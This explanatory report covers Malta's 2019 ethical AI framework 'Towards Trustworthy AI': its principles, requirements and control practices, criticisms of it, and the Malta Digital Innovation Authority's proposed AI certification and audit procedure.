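# Malta's 2019 Ethical AI Framework, "Towards Trustworthy AI", and Its AI Certification Programme

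## What is the framework, and why did Malta write it?

*Malta: Towards Trustworthy AI* is a set of ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) that the government of Malta published in October 2019. The Malta.AI Taskforce, which the government had appointed to plan its AI policy, wrote the guidelines under the Parliamentary Secretary for Financial Services, Digital Economy and Innovation, a junior minister in the Office of the Prime Minister. The first of the four chapters gives Malta's aims and reasons. The second contains ethical principles and the requirements that follow from them, the third lists steps an organisation can take to meet those requirements, and the fourth announces a state certificate for AI systems.

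The framework has no legal force, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The taskforce described it as a supplement to existing law. It let "AI practitioners", the people and organisations that design, train, deploy or run AI systems, judge which suggestions suited their case. Other laws, such as the European Union's data protection rules, already require some of what the framework recommends.

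Malta is an EU member state that had just under half a million inhabitants in 2019. Its government wrote the framework as part of a plan to bring AI companies to the islands. It modelled the plan on what it had done for blockchain a year earlier.

### The blockchain laws of 2018

A blockchain is a kind of distributed ledger, which is a database that many computers share and keep synchronised. The Maltese government wanted to be the first in the world with rules for blockchain. On 16 February 2018 Silvio Schembri, the parliamentary secretary, unveiled a consultation paper on a new authority and said that three draft laws were in preparation. Mifsud Parker and Vassallo (2018) reported the announcement that day in *Launch of Malta Digital Innovation Authority Framework*. Parliament passed the legislation on 4 July.

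One of the laws created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), which was formally set up on 15 July 2018, according to Ganado Advocates' *Malta Digital Innovation Authority now formally set up* (2018). The Parliament of Malta's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority Act* (2018) gave the MDIA the job of promoting new technology, helping to make Malta a centre of excellence for it and guarding the country's reputation in the field. The MDIA is also to regulate that technology, protect the people who use it, and promote "and if required enforce" ethical criteria in its design. This ethics mandate predates the AI plan. The Act also allowed, but did not require, the MDIA's board to set up a National Technology Ethics Committee.

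A second law, the Parliament of Malta's *Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act* (2018), or ITAS Act, lets anyone who runs an "innovative technology arrangement" (ITA) apply to have the MDIA certify it. A schedule to the Act defines ITAs as distributed ledger software, smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically), and anything else that the minister designates on the MDIA's recommendation. The schedule did not list AI, but the minister could add it this way without a new Act.

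Certification was voluntary, although Chambers and Partners, a publisher of legal guides, noted that another regulator, such as the financial services authority, could still require it. The government's reasoning, which it later explained in *Malta Ultimate AI Launchpad* (2019), was that well-intentioned firms would seek a mark of recognition without being forced to.

### From the AI vision to the framework

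In early October 2018, the prime minister, Joseph Muscat, told the DELTA Summit, a technology conference in Malta, that the country was looking into AI. The ITAS Act came into force on 1 November, according to Mondaq's *Virtual Financial Asset Act and Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act* (2018). The next day, at the Malta Blockchain Summit, Schembri announced a national vision for AI and a taskforce to develop it, according to Chetcuti Cauchi's *Malta developing national AI strategy*.

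Schembri's launch slides, the Government of Malta's *Malta AI Vision Towards a National AI Strategy* (2018), state, "We wish to replicate what we have done in the Blockchain sector." The government aimed to be among the top ten countries with an AI policy. Ethics was an objective from the start, along with tax and regulatory measures to attract foreign investors and an offer of the country as a test bed for AI companies. The slides also describe the MDIA's ethics committee as already established by law, which overstates what the Act did.

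Wayne Grixti chaired the taskforce, with nine members and a secretary drawn from business, universities, law and public policy. By the time the work was finished, he was also chief technology officer of the MDIA, the body that would issue the certificates. The government had initially invited SingularityNET, an AI firm, and the team behind Sophia, a humanlike robot, to contribute to the taskforce, and had floated a pilot project for a robot citizenship test. Neither group is on the framework's list of taskforce members.

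Malta would have needed an AI strategy in any case. Every EU member state was to write one under the Coordinated Plan on AI that the European Commission published in December 2018.

The first public text came on 21 March 2019, when Schembri opened a consultation on a high-level policy paper, *Malta – Towards an AI Strategy*, with comments due by 22 April. Mamo TCV Advocates' *The Ultimate AI Launchpad* shows that the paper already carried the slogan "the Ultimate AI launchpad". In its announcement, *The first details of Malta’s Artificial Intelligence policy* (2019), the Government of Malta promised a national ethics framework that would "mandate trusted, ethical, transparent and unbiased use of AI". The draft that followed in August contained no mandatory requirements. The March wording may have been loose, or the government may have been influenced by the EU's expert guidelines, which appeared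 in April and were also voluntary. It may also have worried that a binding code would put off investors.

The taskforce's ten-member Legal and Ethical Group, chaired by Jackie Mallia, drafted the framework. The government published the draft on 9 August 2019 and took comments until 6 September. In the press release, the Government of Malta's *Launch of public consultation on ‘Malta Towards Trustworthy AI’* (2019), Schembri said that the framework would guide AI projects but that its most important purpose was to build public trust. He also said that it would eventually lead to certification.

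On 3 October 2019, at the second DELTA Summit, Schembri launched the national AI strategy together with the certification programme and called the framework a core component of the strategy (Government of Malta, *Launch of Malta’s National AI Strategy and the first-world AI Certification programme*, 2019). The revised framework dates from the same month, but the exact day is uncertain. In his foreword to the strategy, Grixti wrote that Malta had published the framework "in parallel" with it, while the chapter on ethics describes the final version as coming shortly afterwards. In the revised text, the taskforce thanked the public, industry and academia for their comments but did not list what it had changed in response.

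### Where the framework sits in the national strategy

The strategy has 72 actions, which the government meant to carry out by the end of 2022, and a longer vision for 2030. Three "pillars" set out Malta's goals for investment and start-ups, AI in the public sector, and AI in private business. Three "enablers" support them: education and the workforce, legal and ethical matters, and infrastructure, including data centres, computing power and software that can handle the Maltese language.

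The framework is action 56, under the legal and ethical enabler. Action 57 is the ethics committee, which now has the task of overseeing the framework, and action 58 is the certificate. In this scheme, ethics is a means to the mostly economic goals set out in the pillars.

The government used "launchpad" to mean a place where companies would develop and test an AI product, try it out on the whole country, and then sell it abroad. It presented Malta's small size as an advantage, because a pilot project that would cover only a town elsewhere could cover the entire nation. It also pointed out that English is an official language and offered financial incentives, including a tax deduction of up to 95% of the gross revenue from qualifying patents and similar assets. The government planned to start with six pilot projects of its own, in traffic, education, health, customer service, tourism and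 utilities. It gave the MDIA the job of monitoring all of this.

### The European and OECD foundations

Malta drew the framework's ethics mainly from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented on 8 April 2019. The European Commission had set up this group and chosen its 52 members, but the group was independent, as Ó Fathaigh (2019) notes in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Its guidelines were expert advice and did not bind companies or member states. The group had published a first draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments.

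The word "trustworthy" in Malta's title comes from these guidelines, where it has a definition. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises its three parts:

- Lawful: the system complies with all the laws and regulations that apply to it.
- Ethical: it respects ethical principles and values.
- Robust: it is sound technically, and its makers have taken its social environment into account.

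Hughes-Jennett points out in *New Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the expert group gave most of its guidance on the ethical and robust parts of trustworthy AI. Existing law covers lawfulness. Malta's taskforce made the same division when it called its framework a supplement to the legal system. It also adopted the EU guidelines' four ethical principles and, under slightly different names, their seven requirements.

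The second foundation is the Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The OECD (2019) called it the first set of intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI. Its 36 member countries adopted the text on 22 May 2019 (the taskforce wrongly gave the date as 21 May), along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Malta had not joined the agreement at the time. The drafters gave the EU text more weight, aiming for consistency with European standards and "due regard" for the OECD's. They also considered the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montréal Declaration and *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineers' professional body IEEE, as well as frameworks from other governments and from technology companies.

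This borrowing made the work quick. The draft framework came out four months after the EU guidelines and less than three months after the OECD text. Malta hoped to stand out with its certificate, which the government claimed was a world first, rather than with the content of its principles.

### The four objectives

The taskforce wrote the framework to four objectives, which it had already announced with the August draft.

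One aim was to build on a human-centric approach, meaning that AI should serve people and improve their welfare. The taskforce set five conditions for this, in line with a European Parliament resolution of February 2019. Design should start from what users need. It should preserve the dignity and self-determination of the people a system affects. A human must remain responsible for the machine, on the principle of "man operates machine". Development should be inclusive, and the result should be equitable, with as little bias as possible.

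Another was respect for the law, human rights and democratic values. Ethical codes have long faced disagreement about values, so the framework starts from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and the EU Charter: human dignity, individual freedom, democracy and the rule of law, equality, and citizens' rights. Malta already has to uphold these as a member state, so no new agreement on values was needed. The framework acknowledges that these rights might not settle every case. An organisation should then also consider its contracts, codes of conduct and own commitments, and what the system's stakeholders expect. This standard is much less definite, and two careful organisations could easily interpret it differently.

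The third objective was to maximise the benefits of AI while preventing and minimising its risks. The taskforce sorted the risks into five types:

- bias, which leads to unfair or discriminatory outcomes;
- a lack of transparency or informed consent when an organisation uses people's data to profile them or make automated decisions;
- poor performance, where a system is less precise or consistent than it should be;
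- decisions that a human operator cannot understand or challenge;
- weakness against corruption or deliberate attack.

"Towards Trustworthy AI" also acknowledged that the Maltese state would have to act as "disruptor and protector" at once. Parliament had given the MDIA much the same dual role in 2018.

The last objective, alignment with emerging international standards, explains why the framework relies on the EU and the OECD. Malta wanted AI products to "springboard" from the islands to other markets, and a purely local code would have been of little use to companies planning to sell abroad. The taskforce promised to update the framework as new guidance appeared and as it learned from the pilot projects.

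### Trust as an economic argument

Malta's reasons for writing the framework were as much commercial as moral. The taskforce argued that AI raises serious questions about rights and security, and that if a country leaves them open, people will not trust the technology and so will not use it. Malta's plan would then fail, because it was offering foreign firms a population ready to adopt their products. The taskforce therefore called a trustworthy AI sector a "necessary condition" of the launchpad.

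"Towards Trustworthy AI" makes a similar argument about individual companies. It says that an organisation that builds ethics into its AI projects and manages the risks well can expect an advantage over its competitors, and that trust earns it a "social license to operate".

The taskforce cited no survey or study for either claim. The first seems plausible. The second is weaker, because customers usually cannot tell a company that has taken care from one that only says it has, so the careful company gains nothing for its extra effort. A voluntary text does not solve this problem by itself. The government's remedy was a public certificate, for which independent auditors would check the system. It was meant to show customers which companies had taken care.

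### The position on new law

The framework left open whether Malta needed a law on AI. The taskforce wrote only that Malta would first carry out a "robust assessment" of how far existing laws and regulations applied.

The strategy gave that work to a new Technology Regulation Advisory Committee of legal experts. The committee was to start with intellectual property and liability, including who owns what an AI system produces when several companies contributed to it, and who is responsible for an automated decision. It would also look for Maltese laws that the technology had made outdated and follow developments at European level. The Government of Malta acknowledged that opinion was polarised between those who thought regulation would stifle innovation and those who thought it the only way to keep AI ethical. It quoted the European Parliament's view that lawmakers should approach a comprehensive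 AI law "with caution", because rules for particular sectors might work better. In the meantime, the government was more interested in loosening rules than in adding them, and the committee was to advise on a regulatory sandbox, where firms could test AI products for a limited time with exemptions from some regulations and safeguards proportionate to the risk.

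## What does the framework ask of people who build and use AI?

The guidance in *Malta: Towards Trustworthy AI* has three increasingly concrete layers: four ethical principles, seven requirements that an organisation can measure and evaluate, and 63 numbered "control practices" for meeting the requirements.

The framework asks designers and trainers to build its requirements into a system's specification from the outset. It asks those who deploy and operate the system to make sure it meets the requirements and to keep monitoring it. It also says users and the wider public should be able to get proof, on request, that the system meets the requirements. The taskforce did not explain what this proof would consist of.

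### The four principles

The taskforce kept the four principles in the EU's order and gave each one an objective and four or five conditions for design and operation.

Human autonomy means that people who interact with an AI system keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". The system should add to human skills and leave people a meaningful choice, and a human should oversee its work. It should not "unjustifiably" coerce, deceive, manipulate or nudge anyone. Malta's framework uses "nudge" where the EU guidelines use "herd". Nudging means steering people without forbidding anything, for example by ticking a box for them in advance. Much ordinary commercial software does this, so Malta's wording covers more products. The word "nudge" was already in the August draft, which Lovin Malta's *What Do You Think About The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence?* quoted, and it stayed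 in the text after the consultation.

Prevention of harm covers people, other living beings and the natural environment, at every stage of a system's life. Systems should be secure and hard to misuse, with as little environmental impact as possible. Developers should take particular care over vulnerable groups and people who hold less power in a relationship, such as employees.

Fairness covers both results and procedures. A system should not discriminate, directly or indirectly, or make existing inequities worse. People who resemble its likely users, and others it will affect, should take part in its development. A human should always be accountable for the system, and there should be an accessible way to complain about it.

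Explicability means that users and other members of the public can understand what a system does and challenge it. They should get clear information about its capabilities and main risks in a form that suits them, and more information when a decision could severely affect their lives. The taskforce made an exception for "black box" systems, whose workings, for technical reasons, nobody can explain. For these, an organisation can instead offer something such as an audit trail or a general description of what the system can do. This is a large concession, because many machine learning systems are black boxes to some degree. Someone turned down by such a system might learn that an auditor can trace the decision without learning the reason for it.

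### The seven requirements

The table lists Malta's requirements in the order the taskforce matched them to control practices. The numbers in the second column show their order in the EU guidelines.

| Malta's framework | EU guidelines | Malta's sub-requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human agency | 1. Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; human agency; human oversight |
| 2. Privacy and data governance | 3. Privacy and data governance | Privacy and data protection; quality and integrity of data; access to data |
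| 3. Explainability and transparency | 4. Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication |
| 4. Wellbeing | 6. Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainable AI; social impact; society and democracy |
| 5. Accountability | 7. Accountability | Auditability; redress; minimising and reporting negative impacts; documenting trade-offs |
| 6. Fairness and lack of bias | 5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation |
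| 7. Performance and safety | 2. Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy; reliability and reproducibility; resilience to attack; fallback plan and general safety |

Malta renamed five of the EU's requirements and added none. It moved safety from second place to last, but the taskforce probably did not consider safety less important, since it wrote that the weight of each requirement depends on how the system is used. The sub-requirements also come from the EU, with minor wording changes.

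Malta's version is less precise about human oversight than the European Commission's, which lists three approaches: human-in-the-loop, where a person can intervene in each decision; human-on-the-loop, where a person monitors the system as it runs; and human-in-command, where a person decides whether and how to use the system. The taskforce left these out and recommended a level of human control "appropriate" to the system and its use.

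### The 63 control practices

The taskforce sorted the control practices into five groups:

- Governance (1–11): An organisation should appoint an ethics officer or make a senior executive responsible for the lawful and ethical use of AI. It can also hire an outside expert for this. It should insure itself against damage the system might cause, or set aside its own money for the purpose.
- Operations (12–41): This group makes up almost half of the list. It includes a data provenance record, which shows where data came from so that staff can trace errors to their source. Developers should also keep an audit trail of how they trained and tested the model, and test it under conditions well outside its normal use.
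- Users and third parties (42–50): Organisations should tell people when an algorithm has made a decision and label chatbots as non-human. Suppliers, customers and workers should have a way to report risks and biases.
- Risk assessment (51–56): Organisations should assess the effects on privacy and estimate what would happen if the system failed or gave wrong results. They should also decide in advance at what point a fallback plan takes over.
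- Deployment (57–63): Before using AI, an organisation should weigh its commercial aims against the risks. It should provide a stop button, or a procedure that safely ends an operation or hands control to a human.

Some of these practices are much weaker than others. Practice 28, for example, is to assess whether a system encourages people to become attached to it. An organisation could find that its system does this, change nothing, and still have followed the practice.

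Most of the 63 have a counterpart in the assessment list at the end of the EU guidelines. That list consists of questions for developers, such as whether they have considered insurance or provided a stop button, and the taskforce rewrote them as instructions. It also added more commercial advice, including weighing business aims, making regular updates to reflect "market behaviour", and considering different laws and values when a company works in several countries. The taskforce made at least one copying error. The EU list gives the type of energy that data centres use as an example of how to measure environmental impact, but Malta's text gives the amount of data they use, which is a poor measure of that impact.

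The control practices in Malta's revised framework follow a provisional version of the EU list, because the framework came out before the EU had finished testing it. According to the European Commission, organisations tested the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and the expert group presented the final version, a self-assessment checklist called ALTAI, in July 2020.

The count of 63 practices is also a little misleading. Practices 12 and 63 are nearly identical, and both 41 and 62 deal with ways for a human to stop or override a system. Two of the stronger measures have no number. They appear only after the numbered list, where the taskforce set out the practices again under the seven requirements. There it recommended a human rights impact assessment and said that independent auditors should be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights.

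### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a company builds a tool that reads job applications and shortlists candidates for an employer. Under the fairness principle, the tool should not produce discriminatory results. The matching sub-requirement is to avoid unfair bias, and the main control for it is practice 17, a strategy against bias in both the data and the algorithm's design.

The company would first look for gaps in its data. If it trained the tool on the employer's past decisions, and the employer had mostly hired men, the tool might learn to prefer men. Removing each applicant's sex from the data might not help, because other details, such as a career break, can indicate it. The company should therefore test the tool on particular groups of applicants and keep testing after the employer starts using it. It should also check whether its development team is representative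 of the people the tool will affect (practice 4) and whether the tool can treat the same application differently on two occasions (practice 21). Practice 38 covers applicants with disabilities.

All of this is fairly clear, but Practice 20 is harder because the company has to adopt a "working definition" of fairness and a way to measure it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Under one common definition, the tool is fair if it shortlists the same share of men as of women. Under another, it is fair if equally qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted. Let T be the share of qualified applicants that the tool shortlists and F the share of unqualified ones. If T and F are the same for both sexes, as the second definition requires, the tool shortlists 0.6T + 0.4F of the men and 0.4T + 0.6F of the women. These are equal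 only when T = F, so any tool that favours qualified applicants must fail at least one of the two definitions.

The framework does not settle which definition of fairness to use. In the numbered list, the definition should match "industry and globally agreed upon definitions" as well as anti-discrimination law, but there was no global agreement. When the taskforce repeated the practice under the fairness requirement, it recommended only that organisations consider several definitions and how common each is. It also set no limit on how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The company makes the choice within the limits set by law.

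The taskforce gave developers another reason to use their own judgement when it warned that removing all bias "may not necessarily be fair", because this can remove characteristics that are important to a decision. That is true of some characteristics, but a company could use the same argument to keep a criterion such as unbroken employment, which tends to count against women.

Under practice 42, a rejected applicant should learn that an algorithm made the decision, unless there are "compelling reasons" not to disclose this, in the public interest or the applicant's own. Practices 46 and 47 provide for redress. It is less certain that the applicant should get an explanation. The principle of explicability covers everyone a system affects, but practice 44 provides for an explanation that "all users" can understand, and the user of a screening tool is arguably the recruiter. An explanation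 may also be hard to produce. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, told the reporters Chris Klöver and Alexander Fanta that work on the EU guidelines had shown above all that explainability needed more research.

### What the taskforce left open

The taskforce was frank about problems of this kind. The framework contains a list of questions that it does not answer:

- Who decides what is justified, particularly when the purpose of a system may undermine human autonomy?
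- How should an organisation define and measure bias and fairness?
- What should happen when a person's preference is unlawful?
- How can results be fair to both majority and minority groups?
- Who sets minimum standards for groups with different norms and laws?
- How can anyone tell whether a system's explanation of its own decision is accurate?

The first question affects much of the text because the conditions on manipulation and nudging apply only when these are unjustified. For all such cases, the taskforce recommended "reasoned, ethical-based reflection" with a wide group of stakeholders to reach a fair and lawful solution.

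For the screening tool, the company might bring together recruiters, job seekers and an equality body. This could well reveal problems the developers had missed. But the company would choose the participants and make the decision if they disagreed. Under Practice 12, it should document the trade-off but need not publish it. The taskforce described no way to refer a dispute to the planned national ethics committee.

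The taskforce also recommended scaling the controls to the risk. The more a decision affects someone, the more open an organisation should be about how the system reached it. But the framework sets no risk categories or thresholds, so two companies selling the same screening tool could reach different conclusions about how much they need to do.

This flexibility was reasonable in 2019. The taskforce noted that control practices for AI were still "in their infancy", and a small firm with a simple chatbot does not need all 63. The framework is useful advice for a company that wants to behave well, but it is less useful to an outsider trying to judge whether the company has done so, because the company has set so many of the standards itself.

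### The objection about jobs

In its *AD submission to the ‘Malta: Towards Trustworthy AI’ consultation document*, Malta's green party, Alternattiva Demokratika (AD), welcomed the August draft's treatment of bias but said that it did not deal sufficiently with the loss of jobs, such as clerical ones. AD wanted the government to publish impact studies with such documents. It also wanted a study of taxes on automation, because machines may cost less than workers and a fall in tax revenue would threaten health care and education. The taskforce had left labour market effects to another document, but AD thought it should have treated everything together.

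The party did not estimate how many Maltese jobs were at risk. MaltaToday's *Study AI's effect on Maltese jobs, say Greens* added a 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation.

The final framework has three control practices that concern workers. Under practice 5, an employer that plans to introduce AI should educate and involve the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. Practice 29 is to assess and counteract negative social effects, such as job losses and loss of skills. Under practice 60, when people and AI share work, the division of tasks should enhance human abilities, and safeguards should guard against relying too much on the system.

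AD's submission is unlikely to have prompted these. All three have close counterparts in the EU assessment list of April 2019, so they were probably already in the August draft. They also do not meet the party's main concern. A company can consult its staff and retrain some of them, but it can do little about a national decline in clerical work or the resulting loss of tax revenue. Those are matters for the state, and the framework contains neither an impact study nor a discussion of tax. The national strategy did include education and the workforce among its enablers, so the government had not ignored the subject, but AD's complaint that it had separated jobs from ethics still applied to the final text.

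### The objection about red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, belonged to the group that wrote the EU guidelines and became one of their sharpest critics. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports his account of the drafting. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The red lines they proposed included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry representatives then pressed to remove the term, and the final version contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

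Metzinger had lost the dispute he was describing, but Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also in the group, gave a similar account. She named the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as a leading opponent of the term. By Klöver and Fanta's count, companies and their associations held 26 of the 52 seats, while only four members were experts in ethics.

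Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes him describing their basis in European fundamental values as "excellent" and the choice of principles as "at least acceptable". However, he thought that the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Most of his criticism therefore does not apply to the principles Malta borrowed, but Malta's framework, like the guidelines, has no red lines.

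The gap is wider on the EU guidelines' "critical concerns". The guidelines still discussed covert AI, citizen scoring, the identification and tracking of individuals, and autonomous weapons as examples. Malta's taskforce did not include that discussion. Its text does not mention weapons, citizen scoring or facial recognition. The closest it comes to facial recognition is a statement that people should have protection from "unjustified surveillance".

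The framework does not ban any use of AI. The taskforce expected organisations to make trade-offs between the principles, although some of the wording sounds absolute, such as the rule that AI "must not cause harm" at any stage. The text is inconsistent on deception. Under fairness, nobody should use AI to deceive people, but under autonomy, deception is wrong only when it is unjustified. For "dual-use" systems, which have both harmless and harmful applications, Practice 26 lists not deploying the system as one precaution to consider. The closest thing to a ban is the rule that people should "always" know when they are dealing with an AI system, and the practice of labelling chatbots has no exceptions.

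Even this rule is only advice. Metzinger wanted "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised" rules, which no voluntary text could have provided. But even without a new law, the taskforce could have told companies which products Malta did not want to host by naming some uses it considered unacceptable.

Metzinger also objected to the term "trustworthy AI", writing that "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy" in an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces in part. He believed the idea's real purpose was to develop future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy. Malta was open about its commercial purpose, so this criticism fits it well. His point about machines applies more to the framework's title than to its contents, since many of the control practices concern what people and organisations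 do.

The EU later prohibited social scoring and certain kinds of biometric surveillance in Article 5 of the AI Act, its binding law of 2024 (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Both are close to items on Metzinger and Bergmann's list.

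## How was certification supposed to work?

Silvio Schembri launched the AI certification programme on 3 October 2019 and called it the first national one in the world. He said it would give applicants "valuable recognition in the marketplace" for developing their systems ethically, transparently and responsibly. The Government of Malta added in the last line of its press release that the programme "is up for consultation".

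The government therefore launched a set of drafts. In a circular issued the same day, *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019), the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) wrote that it was still "in the process of expanding" its certification to AI. It invited comments until 1 November on four documents: the main guidelines, instructions for writing a blueprint, a nomenclature for the parts of an AI system, and a list of objectives for auditors. A week after the launch, the MDIA's chief executive, Stephen McCarthy, promoted the programme at a conference in Amsterdam. He said that vetting AI software "will make Malta the first country in the world" to certify AI as trustworthy, according to the MDIA's *MDIA showcased Malta’s AI Strategy at World Summit AI* (2019).

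### Did the law cover AI?

In October 2019 the MDIA probably had no power to certify an AI system that did not involve a blockchain. The minister could extend the ITAS Act to other technology, but this happened only a year later, through Legal Notice 389 of 2020. The Parliament of Malta's text of the Act shows the amended version in force on 9 October 2020.

MaltaCEOs' *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology*, an article written from the MDIA's perspective, quotes the main change. The MDIA could now consider "software and other architectures" outside blockchain if they were for use in sectors "of a risky or critical nature". In these sectors, a failure or misuse could cause death, grave harm to people's well-being or rights, large losses of assets, or serious environmental damage. The quoted wording would cover an AI system that helps doctors diagnose patients,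 although it does not name AI. It might also cover the tool for screening job applicants, since misuse could harm their rights. It would presumably not cover a program that recommends restaurants, even though such a program would have met the definition of AI in the MDIA's 2019 draft.

Even after the legal notice, sources differed on whether the scheme had already been extended to AI. In the Malta chapter of Global Legal Insights' *AI, Machine Learning & Big Data* (2021), three lawyers at Ganado Advocates wrote in May 2021 that the scheme was "now being extended to cover AI". By contrast, the OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), a database entry that Malta's contact point supplied, states that the MDIA "has expanded" it. The entry does not date the expansion and lists the programme under higher education courses, so it is weak evidence.

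It is also unclear whether the MDIA ever issued final guidelines. The main guidelines, the nomenclature and the audit objectives are all dated 3 October 2019, so they describe the procedure the MDIA proposed, which may have changed later.

### What counted as AI

An AI-ITA was software whose logic rested on underlying data sets and that had at least one of four functions:

- It uses the knowledge it has acquired flexibly, to perform tasks or reach goals.
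- It evolves, adapts or produces results by interpreting and processing data.
- Its logic involves acquiring knowledge, learning, reasoning, solving problems or planning.
- It predicts or approximates results for inputs that it has not met before.

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) also listed ten techniques, any one of which could qualify a system: machine learning, neural networks, pattern recognition, natural language processing, predictive systems, fuzzy systems, expert systems, optimisation algorithms, probabilistic classifiers and cluster analysis. Some of these, such as expert systems and fuzzy systems, are decades old. An expert system applies knowledge that people have written down for it, and a fuzzy system works with degrees of truth instead of a plain yes or no. The MDIA's *AI-ITA Nomenclature* (2019) counts stored human knowledge as a data set, so even an expert system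 rests on one.

The definition is very broad. Much ordinary software produces results by processing data, and a simple spam filter is a probabilistic classifier. Because the scheme was voluntary, this breadth mostly meant that more companies could apply. It would have been a serious fault in a compulsory scheme, where it would have burdened harmless products. The MDIA also reserved the right to publish a list of AI software that it would never treat as an ITA.

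### From application to certificate

An applicant would first send the MDIA a form, a business model, a blueprint and a non-refundable instalment of the fee. The business model had to show how the applicant would finance the system and how it had considered fairness, bias, explainability, social inclusion and the avoidance of coercion. Applicants from outside Malta also needed a resident agent there.

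Every later step was based on the blueprint, in which the applicant described the system's purpose, boundaries, data sources, algorithms and limitations, and how it would react to unexpected inputs. The applicant also had to give the percentage of accurate results if the system could calculate it. The draft guidelines set no minimum for this percentage.

The MDIA would then decide whether the people behind the system were "fit and proper", a phrase that financial regulators use for people of good repute. It would examine the applicant, a company's administrators and any shareholder with more than 25%. The definition of a shareholder includes some holders of digital tokens, a sign of how much of the text came from the blockchain scheme.

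If all this was in order, the MDIA would send a letter of intent, which could list problems for the applicant to solve. The applicant then had to hire a systems auditor from the MDIA's register. Before the audit began, the MDIA had to give the auditor a "green light", meaning that it considered the auditor competent to examine that system. The audit report was due within three months of the green light, along with the second instalment of the fee. If the MDIA accepted the report, it would issue a certificate valid for two years and enter the system in a public register. The owner had to display the certificate on the system.

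A system could get a conditional certificate while its owner fixed a technical problem that would take time, but only if the system was running or nearly finished when the ITAS Act came into force in November 2018. This cut-off made sense for blockchain projects older than the Act, but it had no obvious purpose for AI and excluded systems whose developers had started work in the year before the guidelines appeared.

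### What the auditor would check

Auditors had to follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than financial accounts, and the MDIA expected each auditor to have at least two specialists, as Business Today's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority certifies fifth systems auditor for innovative technologies* reported. The audit was meant to give "reasonable assurance", which means the auditor gathers enough evidence to reach a positive opinion with high, but not complete, confidence.

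The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI-ITA Systems Audit Control Objectives* (2019) lists 65 items for the auditor to cover. Most would suit any online service, such as those on backups, access rights, malicious software, background checks on staff and the disposal of personal data. A few are more closely related to AI. For example, the owner had to document the quality, source and timeliness of the system's data and evaluate the system's direct and indirect adverse effects on users and third parties.

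Only two of the 65 objectives mention the ethical framework or its principles. One required the blueprint to define measures for complying with the framework, "as deemed appropriate". The other required the owner to identify ethical risks and publish those that affected outside users and third parties, with an explanation and the steps taken to reduce them. This is less than the taskforce had suggested in *Malta Towards Ethical and Trustworthy AI* (2019), the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's copy of the framework, where it wrote that certification would "largely be based" on the framework.

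### A timetable for a new system

The MDIA distinguished two types of audit and left the details to separate guidelines for auditors. In assurance work generally, a Type 1 audit checks whether controls exist and are well designed on a given date, while a Type 2 audit checks whether they worked over a period. The MDIA's rules fit this usage. A system that had been live for at least six months went straight to a Type 2 audit, which its owner then had to repeat every year. Any other system started with a Type 1 audit because it had little or no record to examine.

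Suppose that the company with the screening tool applied in January 2021, before the tool was live, and that each audit started on the day of its green light. The dates below are invented, but the intervals between audits, reports and renewal follow the draft guidelines.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2021 | The company applies and pays the first instalment |
| 1 March 2021 | The MDIA sends a letter of intent |
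| 1 April 2021 | The Type 1 audit begins |
| 1 July 2021 | The Type 1 report is due |
| 1 August 2021 | The MDIA issues the certificate |
| 1 October 2021 | The tool goes live |
| 1 April 2022 | The first Type 2 audit begins, covering the six months to 31 March |
| 1 July 2022 | The first Type 2 report is due |
| 1 April 2023 | The second Type 2 audit begins |
| 1 May 2023 | The application for renewal is due |
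| 1 July 2023 | The second Type 2 report is due |
| 1 August 2023 | The certificate expires |

The guidelines are inconsistent about the timing of the first Type 2 audit. According to the text, it comes "following 6 months from" the date the system goes live, which in this case means after 1 April 2022. But according to the table beside it, the audit starts "within six (6) months" of that date, so an auditor could begin as early as November 2021, with a month of records, and would have to begin by 1 April 2022. The MDIA probably meant the former, since it required six months of operation before any other system could have a Type 2 audit.

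On this timetable, the MDIA would wait eleven months after certifying the tool for an auditor's first evidence of how it worked in real use. The delay could be much longer, because a certified system had twelve months to go live before the MDIA might suspend its certificate. If the company took the full twelve months, the first Type 2 report could arrive on 1 May 2023, 21 months into a 24-month certificate. Until then, employers who saw the certificate would be relying on a check of the tool's design.

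### How voluntary ethics became a test

A company that applied for a certificate had to comply with the framework or justify each exception. Codes for company boards often use a similar approach, called "comply or explain". The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) could refuse to certify AI that "does not satisfy" the framework. The MDIA also listed the framework among the legal obligations that applicants had to show they met, alongside the laws on money laundering, data protection and consumer rights.

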